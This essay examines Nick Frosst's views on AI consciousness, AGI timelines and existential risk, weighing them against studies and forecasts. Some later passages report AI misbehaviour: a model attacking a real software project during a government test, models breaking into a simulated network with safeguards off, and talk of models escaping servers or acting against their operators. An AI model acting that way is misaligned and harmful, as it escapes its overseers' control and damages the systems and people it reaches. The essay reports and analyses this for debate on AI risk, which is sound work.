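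Neither the university's account nor BetaKit's gives a theory behind the ranking. A tree is alive and will die, so the ranking would fit his guess about bodies and mortality, but he is not on record as making that connection. The ranking shows that he separates consciousness from ability, since trees cannot do tasks such as summarising a phone call. A year later, in Romanska's paraphrase, he told AI safety trainees that scenarios in which machines become self-aware are unrealistic. That is consistent with the ranking, because self-awareness is much more than minimal experience.

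### Checklists and self-reports

In 2023 the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, with 17 colleagues, tried to assess AI consciousness by more than intuition. They listed 14 properties that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when a limited-capacity workspace broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so the list includes having such a workspace. The more of these properties a system has, the stronger the case for taking its consciousness seriously. The group concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

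Two of the 14 properties, agency and embodiment, are close to Frosst's concerns. Agency means learning from feedback and choosing outputs in pursuit of goals. Embodiment here means having and using a model of how one's own actions change what one perceives. An agent trained by reinforcement to complete office tasks more plausibly has agency than the chatbots of 2023 did. However, the list doesn't support Frosst's ranking, because a tree has few if any of the properties and a language model would probably rank above it.

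To rank the tree higher, Frosst would need a theory that ties consciousness to life, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth's. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on a living body's constant work to keep itself going, in which case the right computation alone would not be enough. In October 2026, he argued that today's AI is not conscious and that fluent speech misleads people into assuming that someone is there (Troy, 2026, *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*). His theory does not require dualism, since living tissue is matter too. But being alive may be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient, so even Seth's theory does not imply that trees are conscious.

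On the other side, Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argued that we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced models are conscious. Some of the most interesting recent evidence concerns whether models can report their own internal states. A model's statement that it feels something is weak evidence by itself, because its training text is full of people saying they feel things. Hinton's chatbot example has a related weakness, because someone tells the chatbot about the prism, so it could compose the right sentence from that information without consulting any state of its own.

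An experiment published in October 2025 by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who was also first author on the rhyming study, removed this shortcut. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models of the time, sometimes replied that it noticed something to do with loudness or shouting, before the concept had affected its writing. With the best settings, this worked about 20 per cent of the time.

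So some self-reports depend on the network's internal state, which one would not expect of a system that only repeats how people talk about themselves. But the ability was unreliable, and detecting a state is not the same as feeling it. The result makes it harder to be confident of a ranking as low as Frosst's, but it doesn't support Hinton's "quite close" either. No existing test can measure how conscious something is, so neither man's ranking can be checked.

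Much of the wider dispute does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* points out that Hinton's worry about highly persuasive AI does not require the AI to be conscious. Frosst's case for its usefulness at work does not require this either.

### People who bond with chatbots

On Terms of Service, Clare Duffy asked Frosst about people who form deep relationships with chatbots and begin to wonder whether the chatbots are sentient. He answered that people formed strange emotional bonds with inanimate things long before language models existed, but that the models heighten the problem and make it "a little weirder". He thinks the remedies are probably still to relieve loneliness, help with mental health and find better ways for people to connect. He called Mark Zuckerberg's idea that everyone might have 15 digital friends "really bleak".

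He does not look down on the impulse. Earlier in the conversation he quoted a line from a J. R. R. Tolkien essay about the human wish to talk to trees and said it resonated with him. He also mentioned the crowds who have gone for years to concerts by Hatsune Miku, an animated singer with a synthetic voice. Nobody takes their devotion as evidence that she has a mind, and Frosst treats attachment to a chatbot the same way. He is less patient with people in the industry. In June 2026 he said that reports keep appearing that "personify statistical models in a way that I think is disingenuous", according to Buteau's *Lessons from Nick Frosst*.

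He is right that attachment is poor evidence of a mind, because people become attached to things with or without minds. But his remedy leaves out the companies that make the chatbots. Unlike a doll, a chatbot answers, and the company behind it can adjust its replies to keep the user talking. Frosst told Maclean's that social media companies had found it easier to make money by making people sad than by empowering them, and a company that sells companionship by monthly subscription could find the same. Cohere sells to businesses, so, as he acknowledged to Duffy, it mostly doesn't have to deal with this problem.

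## Why he expects neither AGI nor a digital god

Frosst thinks that people who befriend chatbots are treating an object as a person, and he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same behaviour. On Terms of Service in February 2026, he said that AGI "just means a computer that you treat as a person". Superintelligence, the usual word for AI far more capable than people, would then be a computer that you treat as a god. He regards both as poorly defined marketing terms, and he said that nobody has the technology for AGI, let alone superintelligence.

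### What the definitions leave out

Frosst said that people who use a language model for a while soon learn what it does well and badly, and don't treat it as they would a person. He also assumed that his host, Clare Duffy, would go on to do other things after the recording, which he doesn't expect of a language model.

Taken literally, Frosst's definition depends on how people treat a machine rather than on what it can do. Some lonely people already treat a chatbot as a person, and Frosst clearly doesn't think that AGI has arrived for them. More importantly, a program could do the work of a good lawyer, accountant and programmer while everyone in the office still treated it as software. This would not be AGI by Frosst's definition, though it probably would be by the one printed in his Maclean's interview, which is systems as smart as humans or smarter. The effects on jobs and security would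 come from the program's work, however people felt about it. His forecast that AGI is not close is therefore compatible with machines matching experts at most office work quite soon, though few listeners would understand it that way.

The definition also matters for regulation. According to BetaKit, Frosst said on the 20VC podcast in September 2025 that the worst rule he could imagine would be one that shut down development on the basis of a "random benchmark" declared to represent AGI. If AGI depends on how people treat a computer, no benchmark can detect it, so no benchmark result can count against his forecast either.

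### The missing inventions

Frosst says that language models are necessary for human-like intelligence but not sufficient. He expects the rest to take "several independent spontaneous inventions" unrelated to the transformer. He doesn't know what these inventions are, so he thinks nobody can say when they will come. Transformers have improved a great deal in five years, but he thinks they have become "very useful parts of a computer" without becoming more like people.

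When Duffy suggested that this meant more than a decade, Frosst replied that one can't make such a prediction. Journalists have sometimes made him sound more certain. A press article reposted by Lifeboat as *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst thinks everyone needs to be more realistic* says he doubts that AI will ever reach AGI, and that if it does, it won't be for a long time. But it quotes him saying something milder, that he doesn't expect "digital gods anywhere, anytime soon".

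Speaking about AGI at a Toronto business conference, Frosst said, "As a scientist, I really don't think that's ever going to happen" (Balakrishnan, 2024, *Cohere's Nick Frosst says it's time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence*). He had just been talking about scaling the technology and throwing money at it, so he was ruling out only that route to AGI. Earlier that year, he had said he saw no reason why people could not one day build a computer with human-like intelligence.

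The weak step is from "nobody can date the inventions" to "not soon". An event that nobody can date could happen next year. Frosst needs another reason to expect a long wait, and the word "independent" supplies one. If n separate inventions are missing and each has a chance p of arriving in any given year, the chance that all of them arrive within t years is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

Frosst gives no numbers, but suppose that three inventions are missing and each has a 10 per cent chance per year. The chance of having all three is then 2 per cent within three years and 28 per cent within ten. Someone who accepts his premise should therefore be very sceptical of AGI by 2029 but much less so of AGI by 2036.

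Frosst gave a second reason in a May 2025 New York Times article, excerpted on Slashdot, where he said that today's technology is "not sufficient to get there". According to the article, the missing idea could arrive tomorrow, but the industry would still need years to develop it. The transformer fits this pattern, since ChatGPT came five years after the 2017 paper.

Both reasons depend on the assumption that research keeps its usual pace. If research went twice as fast, the chance in the example would be 10 per cent instead of 2 for the next three years, and 68 per cent instead of 28 for the next ten.

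They also assume that the missing pieces are separate from the transformer. But Gomez, one of the transformer's inventors, said on Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026) that when a rival design offered a way to handle much longer texts, researchers built its ideas into the transformer and kept the old name. Models that reason at length before answering, one of the biggest advances of recent years, still run on transformers. Gomez thinks the transformer may remain the platform for a very long time. The next missing ability could also be added to it, and Frosst has given no argument that it can't.

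### GPT-5 and computing power

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. The agenda for 20VC's *Cohere Founder, Nick Frosst* (2025), published on 1 September, includes the question of whether the model proves that scaling laws are "BS". The host, Harry Stebbings, thought GPT-5 was worse than its predecessor, although it had taken more computing power to train. BetaKit paraphrases Frosst as concluding that the release showed more hardware may not be the way to build a better product.

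Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues estimated in 2020 that ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, so the laws always implied that further improvement would take ever more computing power. They don't predict how much better a product will seem to its users, so a disappointing product can't refute them. GPT-5 was a poor test of the laws in any case. Epoch AI later estimated that it took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

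A more detailed assessment from the same month supports half of what Frosst said. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jump. But he also looked at how long a software task can take a person before models fail at it more than half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this figure, which had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. At the 2025 rate, the length of task grows more than sixfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

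So although no single release made a leap, models were improving faster than before, partly because developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. That supports Frosst's view that computing power alone is not enough. It supports his claim about unrelated inventions less, because developers applied the new training to the same kind of network.

### Who gains from a digital god

Frosst offers two explanations for the talk of AGI. One is the old human wish, which he shares, to make something in our own image and talk to it. The other is fundraising. He told Duffy that a promise to build "infinite digital people" appeals to venture capitalists, and that when that was no longer enough, the promise became to build a digital god.

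He was most critical of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 20VC he called it "academically disingenuous" for Altman to promote the technology's power while also warning that it might threaten humanity. In May 2026 he told Maclean's that much of the alarmism came from people trying to raise lots of money, and that it had made his own job harder.

The charge of insincerity is hard to prove, and Altman's earlier writing counts against it. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The fundraising explanation also fails for Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has no AI company to finance.

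Cohere gains from the opposite message. It had raised about $1.5 billion by September 2025, far less than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could spend. Gomez told Newcomer Pod that Cohere is not trying to compete at the frontier, because a spending competition is "a losing race", and that most companies are still catching up with models up to two years old. This strategy works only if the frontier labs don't soon build something that makes older models hardly worth buying. Customers who expect AGI in 2027 have reason to wait, or to buy from the company closest to it, while those who expect something like the personal computer can sign a contract with Cohere now.

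Cohere also sells customers control over their AI. Gomez argues that countries that rent AI from foreign firms risk losing access to it, and Cohere cannot switch off a model that runs on a customer's own machines. That pitch is easier to make for dependable administrative software than for a technology whose leading version changes everything. Nolan (2026) writes in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that the company formed by Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha would be worth around $20 billion.

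Frosst's warning about other companies' finances is more persuasive than his attack on their motives. He told Duffy that companies that will be profitable only if AGI arrives in the next few years face a very difficult time. The warning holds even if AGI is possible, as long as it arrives after their debts come due.

### Does the industry agree with him?

According to Frosst, "pretty much everybody who works in the industry who isn't posting on Twitter" thinks that language models are necessary but insufficient. The exception for people posting on Twitter helps his claim because it excludes many of those who disagree in public.

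His best evidence is a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society. More than three-quarters of respondents said current methods were unlikely to lead to AGI, which is very close to his own claim. But most respondents were academics, and they answered well before the models of 2026 came out. The result also doesn't show when they expected AGI, since a researcher can think it requires a new idea and expect that idea soon.

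His shows of hands are much weaker evidence. At the CNN recording, held at Ludlow House, a members' club in New York, nobody raised a hand to say they expected AGI within three years. But Frosst had already argued his case for a quarter of an hour, and had just told the audience that pretty much nobody ever says yes. He joked that Altman must only spend time in rooms where everybody says yes. That may be true, but Frosst's audiences aren't a random sample either.

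Newer evidence makes the claim of near agreement harder to sustain. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

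Frosst could accept all of this and still say that Anthropic is building a better language model faster. The acceleration would undermine his forecast only if it also brought the missing inventions closer. The evidence on that is mixed, since models in Epoch AI's October test were poor at inventing a new training method even with plenty of computing power.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in response to METR's estimate. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks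 before 2028. Either forecast could come true without anyone treating such a system as a person.

These forecasts change quickly. Before November, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved his date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Individual dates that shift this much within a year deserve little trust, though both changed because progress was faster than the forecasters had expected.

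In late November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at 65 per cent. He means an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can, a lower standard than outperforming experts. These forecasts don't show that Frosst is wrong about AGI, but he is wrong to say that hardly anyone serious disagrees with him.

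Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a position between the two camps in November. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's results on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their view supports Frosst's comparison with the personal computer better than his own argument does, because it doesn't depend on any invention being missing. Even if a machine already matched their best employees, offices could take ten years to reorganise around it.

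The most awkward disagreement for Frosst comes from his Cohere co-founder, Gomez. In June 2024 Gomez said it would "take us a while to exceed human capabilities uniformly", according to Magzter's *COHERE CEO SKEPTICAL OF AN AI DOOMSDAY*. Two years later, asked on Newcomer Pod whether we are at AGI today, he answered "in many respects, yes", because AI is general and can basically exceed people at whatever problem its developers apply it to. That was too generous, given how models still do on open-ended research. The two founders are partly using the word differently, since Gomez was talking about the range of problems AI can solve and Frosst about how people treat it. But that doesn't explain their disagreement over whether AI is becoming more like people. Gomez also said that earlier machines, such as the loom, were very unlike us, whereas today's AI "looks so much more like us" that it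 may displace more workers. Four months earlier, Frosst had said that transformers were not getting more like people.

### Present harms and existential risk

When Duffy asked Frosst whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or people permanently losing control of their future, he said no. He treated whether AI is dangerous as a separate question, because people can misuse anything this powerful. He is particularly worried about economic inequality and also named misinformation. According to Romanska, he added AI's growing demand for energy in his June 2026 talk to AI safety trainees.

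He thinks social media platforms should verify that their users are human while protecting their privacy. On inequality, he pointed to the unions, workers' rights and five-day week that came out of the Industrial Revolution, and said governments, unions and employers should be working on equivalents now. He doesn't expect a jobs apocalypse, but he said a good outcome "requires policy".

Frosst thinks discussing extinction does a disservice to people who want to talk about these existing problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a similar claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic AI risks made participants more concerned about them without reducing their concern about present harms. The two subjects may still compete for legislators' limited time, but Frosst has offered no evidence that they do.

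He also called the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI development "pretty silly" in retrospect, and said that this discussion had mostly passed. At the Vector Institute's research conference in February 2026, he asked who thought that language models were an existential threat. A few hands went up, and he argued that there would have been many more in 2023, according to BetaKit's *Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI*. The discussion had resumed by November, when Scripps News covered METR's finding under the headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

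Romanska reports that Frosst considers it unrealistic to expect machines to escape their servers or become self-aware. Escape wouldn't require self-awareness, because software can act against its operator's wishes without being aware of anything. Hinton's warning about AI acting independently of human control therefore doesn't depend on a digital god with an inner life.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report gives Frosst some support. METR's best guess was that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low. But it based this mainly on the models not being capable enough, and put less weight on safeguards or training. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible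 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If models are safe mostly because they are weak, making them stronger removes the protection. Frosst sets no time limit on his "no", so he needs a reason that will still hold for much more capable models.

### Safety as obedience

There is a good case for Frosst's rule that a model should follow only the deployer's preamble. Each organisation can read and change its own instructions, and none has to accept the moral views of a company in San Francisco.

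But a preamble cannot cover every situation. In the rest, the model does whatever its training has made likely, so developers influence its norms whether they mean to or not. A perfectly obedient model will also follow a malicious preamble, so a deployer can use it to flood a platform with misinformation, one of the harms Frosst worries about most.

His approach also assumes that developers can make models obey reliably. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had attacked a real software project during a test, though no harm resulted. Frosst does say that developers should train models to follow the preamble "as much as possible", but many safety researchers are trying to find out how much is possible.

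Computer security offers a rare chance to check one of his predictions. At their June 2025 debate, Hinton warned that language models would find creative new ways to get people's passwords, and Frosst called it "unlikely" that they would hack passwords, according to BetaKit. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The conditions were favourable, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The test was also not specifically about passwords. Even so, taking over a hardened network is harder than the password hacking Frosst thought unlikely, and both models did original security research during the test.

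This doesn't make extinction likely, but it is a reason to distrust his judgment about which dangers are far off. His preamble rule wouldn't help much here either, because an attacker who runs a model on their own machines is its deployer and writes the preamble.
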